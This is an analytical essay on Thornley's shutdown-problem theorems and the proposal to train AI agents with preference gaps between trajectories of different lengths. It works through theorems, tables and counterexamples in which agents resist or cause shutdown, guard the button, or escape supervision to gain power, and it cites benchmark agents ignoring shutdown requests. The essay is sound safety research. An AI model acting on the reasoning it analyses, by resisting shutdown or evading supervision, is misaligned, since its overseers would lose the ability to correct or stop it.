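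Even a single preference between trajectories of the same length makes the theorem relevant to shutdown. Thornley gives a version with one short trajectory, *s*, and two long ones, *l*₁ and *l*₂, where the agent prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁. The agent can't be neutral between *s* and both long trajectories. If it lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₁, it prefers *l*₂ to *s*, so it has a reason to stay on when staying on would bring *l*₂. If it lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₂, it prefers *s* to *l*₁, so it has a reason to shut down early when the alternative is *l*₁. A designer could avoid this by building an agent with no preferences between trajectories of the same length, but such an agent would choose among them at random and would be useless.

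### Thirty-six comparisons

Thornley illustrates the extent of the problem with an agent that discovers facts. The agent can find 0 to 5 facts in a short trajectory and 0 to 5 in a long one, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each short trajectory with each long one gives 6 × 6 = 36 pairs. For each short trajectory, the agent can lack a preference in at most one pair. If it lacked a preference between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 2, for example, it would have to prefer the long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one with 3, because it prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the long one with 2. So the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30.

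Suppose the agent simply counts facts and doesn't care how long it runs. In the table below, S means it prefers the short trajectory, L means it prefers the long one, and a dash means it lacks a preference.

| | Long, 0 | Long, 1 | Long, 2 | Long, 3 | Long, 4 | Long, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 0 | – | L | L | L | L | L |
| Short, 1 | S | – | L | L | L | L |
| Short, 2 | S | S | – | L | L | L |
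| Short, 3 | S | S | S | – | L | L |
| Short, 4 | S | S | S | S | – | L |
| Short, 5 | S | S | S | S | S | – |

This agent neither favours nor disfavours running longer in itself, and it has six dashes, the maximum. It still prefers staying on in 15 pairs and shutting down in another 15. Given the other conditions of the First Theorem, each of these preferences leads the agent to interfere with the button when it faces that pair. A preference-gap agent would have dashes in all 36 cells. It could still be useful because it could rank the six short trajectories among themselves and the six long ones among themselves.

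An agent won't meet every pair equally often, so the share of pairs with a preference doesn't measure how often it will interfere. An agent that keeps the facts it has found and finds more by staying on will mostly face choices in the upper right of the table, where the long trajectory has more facts, so it would prevent shutdown much more often than cause it.

Real agents may also be less exact, which leaves more room for neutrality. Thornley asks only that a useful agent have many preferences over trajectories of the same length, and that it mostly prefer more facts to fewer. Suppose the agent distinguishes only between a poor result of 0 to 2 facts and a good result of 3 to 5. It could then be indifferent in all nine pairs of poor results and all nine pairs of good ones, or 18 of the 36 pairs. But given the choice, it would be as likely to find 3 facts as 5. By contrast, an agent that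 strictly ranks 100 results at each length can lack a preference in at most 1% of the pairs. An agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown less often the more finely it distinguishes between results.

### The Third Theorem and the price of staying on

The First Theorem assumes that an agent loses nothing by manipulation, and the Second doesn't specify how strong the agent's preferences are. They therefore leave open whether most agents would avoid manipulation because they would lose too much by it. Thornley's Third Theorem is a reason to doubt that they would, at least if they are patient enough to be useful.

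In the theorem, the agent's utility at a timestep is a number representing the extent to which it achieves its goals at that timestep. We can then write a trajectory as a list of utilities that ends when the agent shuts down, such as ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩. *Pareto Indifference* justifies this shorthand by requiring the agent to be indifferent between any two trajectories with the same utility at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. The theorem also assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness.

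A patient agent gives up some utility now to get more later. A perfectly patient agent doesn't care about the order of its utilities, so it is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. The Third Theorem requires much less patience than this. Let **a**, **b** and **c** be sequences of utilities, possibly empty, let *i* and *j* be the utilities at an earlier and a later timestep, and let *e* be a positive amount. The examples use *i* = *j* = 10, *e* = 5 and *k* = *l* = 2.

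| Name | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base | ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, *j*, **c**⟩ | ⟨10, 10, shutdown⟩ |
| Invest | ⟨**a**, *i* − *e*, **b**, *j* + *ke*, **c**⟩ | ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ |
| Splurge | ⟨**a**, *i* + *e*, **b**, *j* − *le*, **c**⟩ | ⟨15, 0, shutdown⟩ |
| Stop | ⟨**a**, *i*, **b**, shutdown⟩ | ⟨10, shutdown⟩ |

*Patience* holds for a given choice of these quantities if the agent prefers Invest to Base and Base to Splurge. It will give up *e* now for *ke* later, and it won't take an extra *e* now if that means losing *le* later. An agent is *minimally patient* if Patience holds for at least one choice. An agent that isn't minimally patient would always take the most utility available at the next timestep. Since every action starts a new timestep, it would plan about one action ahead, and Thornley expects it would look to us as if it were "flailing wildly". A useful agent has to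 satisfy Patience in many cases.

The proof compares Base with Stop, which is the same trajectory cut short by a press of the button. There are three cases:

- *The agent prefers Base to Stop.* It also prefers Invest to Base, so by Transitivity it prefers Invest to Stop. It will accept *e* less at the earlier timestep to avoid shutdown and collect *j* + *ke* later.
- *The agent prefers Stop to Base.* It also prefers Base to Splurge, so it prefers Stop to Splurge. It will forgo an extra *e* at the earlier timestep in order to shut down.
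- *The agent is indifferent between Base and Stop.* Transitivity carries the preference for Invest over Base across to Stop, and likewise the preference for Base over Splurge. So the agent prefers Invest to Stop and also prefers Stop to Splurge.

In every case, the agent prefers Invest to Stop or Stop to Splurge, so it will sacrifice some utility to stay on or to shut down. In the numerical example, an agent in the first case prefers ⟨5, 20, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩ and therefore halves its early result to keep running.

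Completeness guarantees that these three cases are the only ones. Without it there is a fourth, in which the agent has a preference gap between Base and Stop. The agent still prefers Invest to Base and Base to Splurge. By Transitivity, it can't prefer Stop to Invest or Splurge to Stop, since either preference would imply one between Base and Stop. But it need not prefer Invest to Stop or Stop to Splurge, so the proof no longer shows that it will sacrifice anything to stay on or to shut down. An agent that satisfies POST is always in this fourth case. Invest, Base and Splurge all have the same length, so the agent can rank them as patiently as its designers want. Stop is shorter, so the agent lacks a preference between Stop and each of the others. Patience alone does not make an agent sacrifice anything to stay on, since the proof also requires the agent to compare trajectories of different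 lengths.

### Fifty facts now or a hundred and one later

Thornley's example returns to the fact-finding agent and counts each fact as one unit of utility. It assumes that an idle timestep is worth nothing to the agent, so that the agent is indifferent between finding 50 facts and shutting down, and finding 50 facts, idling for a timestep and then shutting down. An agent of any reasonable use should also prefer 101 facts at the second timestep to 50 facts at the first, if it runs for the same time either way. This gives

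⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

By Transitivity, the agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. Instead of finding 50 facts at the first timestep, it will use all of those resources to prevent shutdown at the second, so that it can find 101 facts then.

The indifference in the middle is between trajectories of different lengths, and it puts this agent in the third case of the proof. A preference-gap agent has no such indifference. It still prefers 101 facts later to 50 facts now when the trajectories are the same length, but it chooses at random between ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which differ in length.

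The theorem compares whole trajectories, but real attempts to resist shutdown can fail. Suppose the agent maximises its expected number of facts, and that it ends up with nothing if it gives up the 50 facts and still has to shut down. It would then resist only if it thought its chance of success was above 50/101, or just under half. Avoiding shutdown must also lead to a large enough gain. In the first case of the proof, the agent accepts the loss of *e* because it gets *j* + *ke* afterwards, but avoiding shutdown doesn't always bring a gain like that. So Thornley says only that the theorem *suggests* a willingness to spend resources on the button. Still, an agent that runs for long enough is likely to meet some situations where the gain is large and success looks probable.

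### Patience against leaving the button alone

More patient agents will pay more. In the definition of Patience, *k* is the number of later units that the agent demands for each unit it gives up now, and a more patient agent demands fewer. With the later gain fixed at 101 facts, the sacrifice grows as *k* falls:

| Later facts demanded for each fact given up (*k*) | Facts the agent will give up now for 101 later |
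|---|---|
| 10.1 | 10 |
| 2.02 | 50 |
| 1.01 | 100 |

The same holds for an agent that prefers to be off, with *l* in place of *k*. So if designers make an agent a more capable planner and keep the theorem's other conditions, the agent will also give up more to control its button.

One response is to train agents to be impatient by giving them less reward for results that come later in training. Thornley finds this promising but points out that every degree of impatience makes the agent somewhat less useful, while any remaining patience leaves it willing to sacrifice something for manipulation. The approach works only if people can ensure that manipulation requires a greater sacrifice than the agent will accept. Impatience also protects less against manipulation for near-term gains. An agent that discounts the future by 1% per timestep values a result 500 timesteps away at less than a hundredth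 of the same result now, but it values a result at the next timestep at 99% of its present value. This discount will hardly restrain the agent if it expects a large gain just after the moment of shutdown.

The Third Theorem also adds to Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike tampering with their buttons, because a patient agent may be willing to give up a good deal to find ways of tampering that the aversion doesn't cover.

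### Local gaps and global gaps

The Second and Third Theorems fail for agents with incomplete preferences, but not all such agents are neutral about shutdown. Most everyday preference gaps, like the ice-cream customer's, are local, which means a large enough improvement to one option closes them. POST requires global gaps, which no such improvement closes.

An agent can have local gaps and still have transitive preferences. Suppose a fact-finding agent gives each trajectory two scores. Both count the facts found, but one adds 20 for a long trajectory and the other subtracts 20. The agent prefers one trajectory to another only when both scores rank it higher. Between trajectories of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. Between a long and a short trajectory, it prefers one only if that one has over 20 more facts. These preferences are transitive, but they are incomplete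 because the agent has no preference between a long and a short trajectory when the difference is 20 facts or fewer.

In the 36 comparisons above, the two trajectories never differ by more than 5 facts, so this agent lacks a preference in all of them and behaves exactly like an agent that satisfies POST. But if it has 5 facts and could find 100 more by staying on, both scores favour staying on, and under the conditions of the First Theorem it prevents the shutdown button from being pressed. The earlier agent that counted tampering as a loss of 20 facts fails in the same way, and designers who tested this agent only on small stakes would not discover the failure.

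The second clause of POST requires a gap between *every* pair of different-length trajectories because even one exception would lead to many others. Suppose an agent prefers one long trajectory, L, to one short trajectory, S. By Transitivity, it must also prefer every long trajectory that is better than L to every short trajectory that is worse than S. These pairs include the ones where the agent has the most to gain from staying on.

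Global gaps divide trajectories into groups, one for each length, with no preferences between groups. Thornley compares this to same-number utilitarianism, a view in population ethics that ranks populations of the same size and treats populations of different sizes as incomparable.

Thorstad illustrates the drawback with small grid worlds in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins and to vary their trajectory-lengths at random. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two timesteps, and pressing a button extends it by three. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because the longer game gives it time to collect both coins. An agent with the new training collects as many coins as it can in whichever game it plays, but it plays the short game about as often as the long one. It would still choose at random however many coins designers added to the long game, so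 there is no limit to how many it could miss. Thorstad objects that longer trajectories are often better because the agent can use the extra time to do good.

Local gaps would limit this loss, since the agent would choose the longer game once that game offered enough coins. But the agent would also prefer staying on to shutting down once staying on offered enough, which would give it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button when the stakes were highest.

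## How a preference gap leads an agent to leave the button alone

A preference gap between being on and being off removes a reason to manipulate the shutdown button, but gives the agent no reason to leave it alone. Better Chances implies that an agent with no preference between its On and Off lotteries has no preference between a higher and a lower chance of staying on. Since manipulation has no downside in the First Theorem's setting, the agent has no preference between Prevent, Leave and Cause, and chooses among them at random. If all three actions are equally likely, the agent manipulates the button two times in three.

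John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related worry in the comments on Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The post shows how an agent with preference gaps can avoid making itself worse off over a series of choices. Roughly, the agent compares whole plans, discards any plan it ranks below another, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred hay, because both plans were permissible at the start.

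Wentworth objected that safety depends on the plan an agent picks, not on the others it could have picked. If one permissible plan ends with the button pressed and another with it unpressed, an agent that picks the second might carry it out like any other plan, keeping the button unpressed and stopping its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough, and that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to prevent this behaviour. Wentworth later said that designers want an agent that turns down every chance to spend resources on getting the button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but still spends resources on doing well in either case.

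Thornley argues in three steps that preference-gap agents will behave like this:

1. POST, together with some conditions that competent agents should meet, implies that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.
2. If the agent also refuses to pay for shifts of probability between options it doesn't rank (a condition with the name ILPACS), it satisfies Neutrality. It never pays a cost merely to shift probability between trajectory-lengths.
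3. If the agent also avoids every option that it ranks below another available one (Maximality), it never resists shutdown in situations where resisting is costly (ReSIC).

### From trajectories to lotteries

POST is about trajectories, so Thornley adds a condition that extends it to lotteries, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Developers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly, but it also follows from POST and three other conditions.

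Under one of these, Negative Dominance, an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y only if it prefers at least one possible trajectory of X to at least one possible trajectory of Y. If X and Y have no trajectory-length in common, POST rules out any such preference, so the agent has no preference between X and Y.

Lotteries whose lengths partly overlap are harder. Suppose lottery A gives the user $3 and lasts one timestep. Lottery B has a two-thirds chance of giving $2 and lasting one timestep, and a one-third chance of giving $5 and lasting two. A seems preferable, because its outcome is better two-thirds of the time and the agent never ranks it lower. But an agent that always reasoned this way would have circular preferences. The table shows six options in three equally likely states of the world, where "short" means one timestep and "long" means two.

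| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each option beats the next in two states and differs from it in length in the remaining state. F beats A in the same way, completing a circle. Acyclicity, the second condition, forbids such circles. The third condition is Non-Arbitrariness. If an agent has any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, it must also have one whenever one such lottery is better than another in nearly every state and never worse. Thornley can build a similar circle however strictly we read "nearly", so the agent can have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries.

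Non-Arbitrariness is the most doubtful of the three conditions, since a trained agent might have a few preferences between such lotteries that follow no general pattern. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. The proof of Neutrality uses only the lack of preference between lotteries with no length in common, which follows from POST and Negative Dominance alone.

### Why resisting is a choice between same-length lotteries

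If allowing and resisting shutdown were certain to lead to different trajectory-lengths, a preference-gap agent would choose between them at random, and so would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that competent agents never face such a choice. For example, an agent might think that resisting gives a 0.01 probability of shutdown at timestep 1 and a 0.99 probability of shutdown at timestep 2, and that allowing shutdown swaps these probabilities. Despite this difference, the two options are same-length lotteries because both give some probability to each length.

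The argument is that a competent agent never gives any trajectory-length a probability of exactly zero. If it did, it would go on ruling out that length whatever it learned, because it updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, which can't raise a probability of zero. It might even accept a bet in which it loses everything if that length comes about and gains nothing otherwise.

This describes an ideal reasoner, but a real agent might round a very small probability down to zero. If it is certain that leaving the button alone means shutdown now and that jamming it means shutdown later, POST makes it choose at random, so it will sometimes jam the button. The training that Thornley proposes includes such choices: a message on the agent's screen offers to delay shutdown by ten timesteps, and the agent learns to answer yes and no at random. Its safety in use therefore depends on whether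 it is at least slightly unsure what its actions will do, and whether it treats uncertain cases quite differently from those in which it learned to choose at random.

### Refusing to pay for better odds

ILPACS stands for "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Thornley illustrates it with a shop that gives away an ice cream and picks the flavour by spinning a wheel. The customer has no preference between the flavours, and the person serving offers to make one of them more likely for a dollar. The customer should refuse, whether the lack of preference is indifference or a preference gap, because the dollar would only change the odds between flavours that the customer doesn't rank.

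To state this exactly, let lottery X give X₁ with probability *p*₁, X₂ with probability *p*₂, and so on up to Xₙ. Let Y give Y₁, Y₂ and so on with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. All these probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that the agent:

- has no preference between any two of X₁, …, Xₙ;
- weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ;
- strictly prefers at least one Xᵢ to its match.

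ILPACS then requires the agent to prefer X to Y, because moving from X to Y changes the probabilities while making at least one outcome worse and none better.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect competent agents to satisfy ILPACS. Suppose that on Mondays the customer can pick a flavour or spin the wheel, and on Tuesdays has to spin but can pay to change the odds. It would be strange to spin on Monday and pay on Tuesday, because a customer with a favourite flavour has no reason to spin on Monday, and one without a favourite has no reason to pay on Tuesday.

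The other reason comes from training. An agent that fetches coffee may choose at random between two identical cups, and its user won't mind. Now suppose a barista will hand over either cup with equal probability, and the agent pays a bribe to raise the chance of the left cup to 0.9. The bribe wastes the user's money, so training will discourage it. Thornley expects this to generalise. If a trained agent chooses at random between two options, its user probably doesn't mind which one the agent gets, and so wouldn't want it to use resources to change the odds.

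### Allowing shutdown at a lower expected payoff

We can derive Neutrality from ILPACS by dividing each of two same-length lotteries, X and Y, by trajectory-length. X₁ is what X gives if the trajectory has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. These parts have no length in common, so the agent has no preference between them. ILPACS therefore implies the precise form of Neutrality, which is that the agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as good at every length and better at one, however differently the two lotteries spread their probability over the lengths.

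Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips and whose users want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep. Resisting uses the effort that would have made that paperclip, but makes the agent much more likely to reach the second timestep, where it can make two.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the short trajectory | 0.9 | 0.1 |
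| Paperclips in the short trajectory | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of the long trajectory | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips in the long trajectory | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because resisting gives 1.8 in expectation and Allow gives 1.2. But Allow gives more paperclips at each length, 1 against 0 in the short trajectory and 3 against 2 in the long one. A neutral agent won't give up a paperclip to make the long trajectory more likely, so it reliably chooses Allow.

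Preference gaps alone do not lead to this result. The earlier agent with two scores, one that adds 20 to every long trajectory and one that subtracts 20, prefers an option only if both scores rank it higher. Suppose it ranks lotteries by their expected scores and counts paperclips instead of facts. One score then gives 3.2 to Allow and 19.8 to Resist, while the other gives −0.8 to Allow and −16.2 to Resist. The two scores rank the options in opposite orders, so the agent chooses at random, even though it has a gap between every short and long trajectory on offer. Adding a score for every possible bonus and penalty would give it global gaps and satisfy both POST and POSL, but it would still choose at random. Petersen models gaps in much the same way, with a set of functions that each measure how desirable an option is. An agent can therefore have all the gaps Thornley asks for and still violate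 ILPACS.

The coffee example therefore doesn't show that a trained agent will satisfy ILPACS. The user doesn't care which cup arrives, but does care whether the agent stops early with $1 or runs on and makes $1 million. As Thornley acknowledges, people would ideally like an agent to prefer some long trajectories to some short ones. POST training makes the agent choose at random even where its user has a strong preference, so the user's wishes give developers no reason to discourage the agent from using resources to make a longer run more likely. Either the agent has to generalize from coffee cups to trajectory-lengths, or developers have to train it directly not to use resources this way. Thornley proposes training it directly by showing it on-screen offers, such as spending ten seconds to make early shutdown less likely, and giving it less reward if it accepts.

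Thornley raises another doubt about what we can infer from random choice. In current systems, the neural network is deterministic. It produces a probability for each action, and randomness enters only when the system draws an action using those probabilities. By Thornley's definition, an agent that chooses at random has no preference, but it might still give something up to change the odds. Thornley expects that it won't, because developers will train agents to satisfy the general principle, but only testing can confirm this.

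### Ruling out resistance altogether

Neutrality covers choices between two options, but an agent usually has more. Maximality extends the argument to any number of options. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the rest.

The last condition, ReSIC, or "Resisting Shutdown is Costly", concerns the agent's situation and its goals. It holds if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing shutdown that:

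- gives positive probability to the same trajectory-lengths;
- is at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, at every length;
- is better at one or more lengths.

Neutrality then makes the agent prefer this way of allowing shutdown to resisting it. By Maximality, the agent never chooses to resist, whatever other options it has. A matching condition also rules out attempts to cause shutdown.

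In the earlier three-way choice, the fact-finding agent ended with 5 facts if somebody pressed its button and 15 if nobody did. If either kind of manipulation takes enough effort to lose the agent a tenth of a fact, manipulating leaves it with 4.9 or 14.9. Leaving the button alone is then better at both lengths, so the agent always does that. The chance of manipulation falls from two-thirds to zero, and any loss above zero would have the same effect. A real network's action probabilities will probably shift more gradually as the loss grows, so designers should want the loss from resisting to be large enough for the agent to notice.

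The same reasoning answers most of Wentworth's worry. The plan "make paperclips and guard the button" takes more effort than "make paperclips and leave the button alone". If leaving the button alone is at least as good at every length and better at one, the agent discards the guarding plan before it picks a plan, so it never has a plan to enforce. This requires ReSIC to hold for whole plans, including plans in which the agent resists only after certain news, and ReSIC is most likely to fail for those.

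Thornley thinks ReSIC holds in almost all situations. Resisting takes at least a little time, energy or computing power, and the agent can rarely also use those same resources directly for its goals. The condition also rules out agents that value resistance for its own sake, since they wouldn't see it as a drawback. And it fails if the best way to pursue a goal happens to block shutdown, as when the agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the button.

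The argument covers attempts to stop people pressing the button, but it relies on the assumption that the agent shuts down once they do. An agent may give up nothing by ignoring a request to stop. On the coding benchmarks that Biyani and colleagues used, most agents that failed to comply simply issued the next command for their task.

### Neutrality+

Neutrality leaves many choices undecided. Suppose an agent working for its user can choose Exploit, which earns $1 now and nothing later, or Invest, which earns nothing now and $3 later. Either way, there is a 1% chance that it shuts down before the later timestep. Exploit is better in the short trajectory and Invest is better in the long one, so Neutrality doesn't rank them, even though a useful agent should invest.

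Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Let *u*ᵢ be the agent's utility function for trajectories of length *i*, and let Xᵢ be what lottery X gives at that length. If X and Y are same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(Yᵢ).

An ordinary expected utility maximiser also multiplies each term by the probability of that length. It chooses X over Y whenever

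Σᵢ P(*i* | X) *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ P(*i* | Y) *u*ᵢ(Yᵢ).

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves out these probabilities, but it still takes account of uncertainty within each length, because *u*ᵢ(Xᵢ) is itself an expected utility. If each dollar or paperclip counts as one unit of utility at either length, the examples come out as follows:

| Option | Short | Long | Sum for Neutrality+ | Expected utility |
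|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.97 |

Both agents invest, but only the expected utility maximiser resists shutdown.

Adding utilities across lengths requires a common scale, which POST doesn't provide. Thornley sets one by training the agent to be indifferent between two gambles. Both give equal chances of a short and a long trajectory, but one pays $1 only if the trajectory is short, and the other pays $1 only if it is long. An agent indifferent between them values an extra dollar equally at both lengths. The agent never has to compare a short trajectory with a long one, since the two gambles are same-length lotteries.

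The investment example shows how Neutrality+ follows. Suppose a third lottery offers equal chances of a short trajectory worth 0 and a long one worth 2.5. By Neutrality, the agent prefers Invest to this lottery, because Invest is just as good at the short length and better at the long one. Moving 1.2 units of utility from the long trajectory to the short one makes the long one worth 1.3 and the short one worth 1.2. Given the common scale, the agent is indifferent to this change. The new lottery is better than Exploit at both lengths, so the agent prefers it to Exploit. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit. Thornley's general proof repeats such moves across as many lengths as necessary. It also assumes that the agent ranks lotteries within each length by expected utility, and that replacing part of a lottery with an equally good part makes no difference if both parts give each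 length the same probability.

Designers can also choose a different scale. If an extra dollar in a run of one length counts only as much as 50 cents in a run of another, the agent acts as though the first length were half as likely. Designers can use this to make it plan for a long run or a short one, but it will always act as though its choices couldn't affect how long it runs. It can do this without a false belief, because it can know exactly how to avoid shutdown and still not count a longer run as a gain. It will also ignore the risk that people will shut it down for stealing, which makes it reckless in some situations.

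### When staying on is good news

An agent that ignores the probability of each length can still care about what happens at that length, which its own choice may affect. Thornley gives a counterexample to ReSIC, *Evidence of Power*, based on suggestions by Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt. The Allow option is the same as before. If the agent resists, it still makes one fewer paperclip at the first timestep, but if it is then still running at the second, it takes this as a sign that it is powerful and expects to make 10 paperclips at that timestep.

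| | Short | Long | Sum for Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Resist, with evidence of power | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Allowing shutdown is better in the short trajectory and resisting is better in the long one, so Neutrality no longer rules out resistance. Under Neutrality+, with a paperclip counting equally at both lengths, the agent compares 10 with 4 and reliably resists.

Changing the scale could reverse this, but the agent would allow shutdown only if a paperclip in the short trajectory counted more than seven times as much as one in the long trajectory. If designers gave dollars the same weights in the investment example, the agent would choose Exploit and pass up the chance to make $3 later instead of $1 now, because it chooses Exploit once the short trajectory counts more than twice as much.

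Thornley gives several reasons to expect little trouble from such cases. One is that still running after *allowing* shutdown is also good news, since it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals. Thornley expects this news to matter more, because agents will probably be less sure about people than about their own power. In the example, though, Allow yields 3 paperclips in the long trajectory, and it would have to yield more than 9 for the agent to choose it under Neutrality+. An agent with bad goals might also draw the less welcome conclusion that people left it running because it was too weak to worry them.

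A better reply is that success with very little effort is stronger evidence of power than success with great effort. Thornley adds an option in which the agent makes a feeble attempt to resist. The agent expects 11 paperclips at the second timestep if the attempt works, but the chance of getting that far is only 0.1001, compared with 0.1 under Allow. Neutrality makes the agent prefer this option to resisting with all its resources, because the feeble attempt does equally well in the short trajectory and better in the long one. Under Neutrality+ the agent also prefers the feeble attempt to Allow, with 11 expected paperclips against 4, so it still resists. But the attempt hardly changes its chance of avoiding shutdown, and Thornley expects people to notice such resistance easily.

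Probability theory supports this reply, because an agent can't learn very much from an event it already expected. In the original example, strong resistance works nine times in ten. Suppose the number of paperclips is never negative and resisting doesn't change how many the agent can make. Then an average of 10 when resistance works means the agent already expected at least 9 from the second timestep if it got there. But under Allow it expects only 2 from that timestep, so evidence of its own power can't account for the whole difference. Perhaps people tend to shut down strong agents and leave weak ones running, or perhaps successful resistance helps the agent make more paperclips, for instance by freeing it from supervision.

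The second possibility, that resistance gives the agent power, is more dangerous. An agent looking for evidence of its power gains most from attempts that will probably fail, but an agent that gains freedom by escaping supervision benefits even if it was sure to succeed. If escape uses few resources and raises output enough, Neutrality+ favours it, and nothing in the condition steers the agent towards a weak method. Thornley's reply deals with this possibility much less well than with resistance that only reveals the agent's power.

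Thornley also points out that evidence matters less as agents become surer of their own abilities and of how people will react, while resisting still uses up resources. This would help with an experienced agent in a familiar setting, but less with one that has just gained new abilities or entered an unfamiliar situation.

Finally, people can make resistance less attractive by refusing to trade with agents that resist, or by training agents to dislike resisting, even if the dislike turns out to be weak and patchy. Suppose that the agent counts resisting as a loss of some number of paperclips at each length. In *Evidence of Power*, a loss of 7 would make ReSIC true. Under Neutrality+, anything above 3 is enough, because the loss counts once for each of the two lengths and the gap between the sums is 6. An agent that maximised expected paperclips would expect 9 from resisting and 1.2 from allowing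 shutdown, so its aversion would have to be greater than 7.8. An aversion less than half that size is enough for the preference-gap agent, provided that it covers the method of resistance the agent finds.

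## Which axioms a preference-gap agent keeps and which it gives up

Thornley points out that people can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. A preference-gap agent violates Completeness. It keeps most of the other conditions, but its neutrality about when it shuts down also leads it to break some rules about probability that most decision theorists assume.

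| Condition | Theorems that use it | Preference-gap agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Second, Third | gives it up, except among same-length lotteries |
| Transitivity | all three | keeps it |
| Option Set Independence | all three | keeps it |
| Backward Induction | First | keeps it |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | can keep it |
| Patience, Pareto Indifference | Third | keeps both, since they only compare trajectories of the same length |
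| Better Chances | First | keeps it at the button but can break it elsewhere |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | keeps a limited version |

### The conditions it keeps

A preference-gap agent can keep Transitivity because the axiom restricts only preference and indifference, and a gap is neither. Thorstad notes that some philosophers reject Transitivity, and that others reject Option Set Independence or Backward Induction. The agent can satisfy all three, so it escapes the theorems whether or not those philosophers are right.

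Adding an option can change what the agent chooses without violating Option Set Independence, because Thornley defines a preference between two options by what the agent reliably chooses when they are the only ones available. Offered a short run worth $1 and a long run worth $1, the agent chooses at random. If a long run worth $2 is added, the agent never picks the $1 long run, because a better option is available, but it may still pick the short run. An observer could mistake this for a new preference for the short run over the $1 long run, but the agent still chooses at random when offered only those two.

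Backward Induction still works if the agent will later choose at random, because it can predict the random choice and include it in the lottery. Sami Petersen's more general model, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, has no rule for how the agent picks between options it can't compare, so ordinary backward induction gives no answer. The paper therefore uses a procedure by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, which solves the problem separately for each option the agent might pick later and then compares the solutions.

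The agent can also be indifferent to having tampered with its button, the condition Thorstad would give up. An aversion to tampering helps, but the agent can escape the theorems without one.

### Complete preferences in use

Completeness fails over the full set of lotteries, but Neutrality+ leaves no gaps between same-length lotteries. Each of these lotteries has a total, the sum of its utilities at each length, and for any two totals, either they are equal or one is higher. Thornley argues that all the options a competent agent faces in use are same-length lotteries. If so, its preferences between those options are complete.

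The gaps have only an indirect effect. Developers create them in training by making the agent choose between runs of different lengths, where each choice guarantees a particular length. Later, if the agent also won't give anything up to shift probability between options it doesn't rank, the gaps lead it to ignore how likely each length is.

The Second Theorem showed that complete preferences make a lack of preference fragile, and this is still true of the agent's choices in use. If two options have equal totals, the slightest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it. But most agents with complete preferences would sometimes count a better chance of staying on as an improvement, while this agent counts only better results in runs of some length. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown makes 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, for a total of 4. If resisting makes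 none in the short run and 4 in the long run, the two options tie. If it makes 4.1 in the long run instead, the agent resists.

The change from gaps to a complete ranking is also abrupt. Suppose the agent can choose a short run that earns $1 or a long run that earns $3. If it is certain of the lengths, it chooses at random. Now suppose each option has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the other length and earning nothing. Adding each option's payoffs across the two lengths gives totals of $1 and $3, so the agent reliably picks the second option, which will almost certainly keep it running. If the first option would instead earn $4 in the unlikely event of a long run, its total is $5 and the agent reliably picks that. Its choice can therefore depend on the payoffs it expects in cases that almost never happen.

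### Why Independence fails

Neutrality compares options one run length at a time, and Thorstad objects that this resembles a bad argument for not paying taxes. On that argument, you shouldn't pay because, whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept the money. This is a bad argument because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. The same reasoning fails in that case because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. A preference-gap agent has no matching preference for a long run over a short one, so it doesn't make the same mistake.

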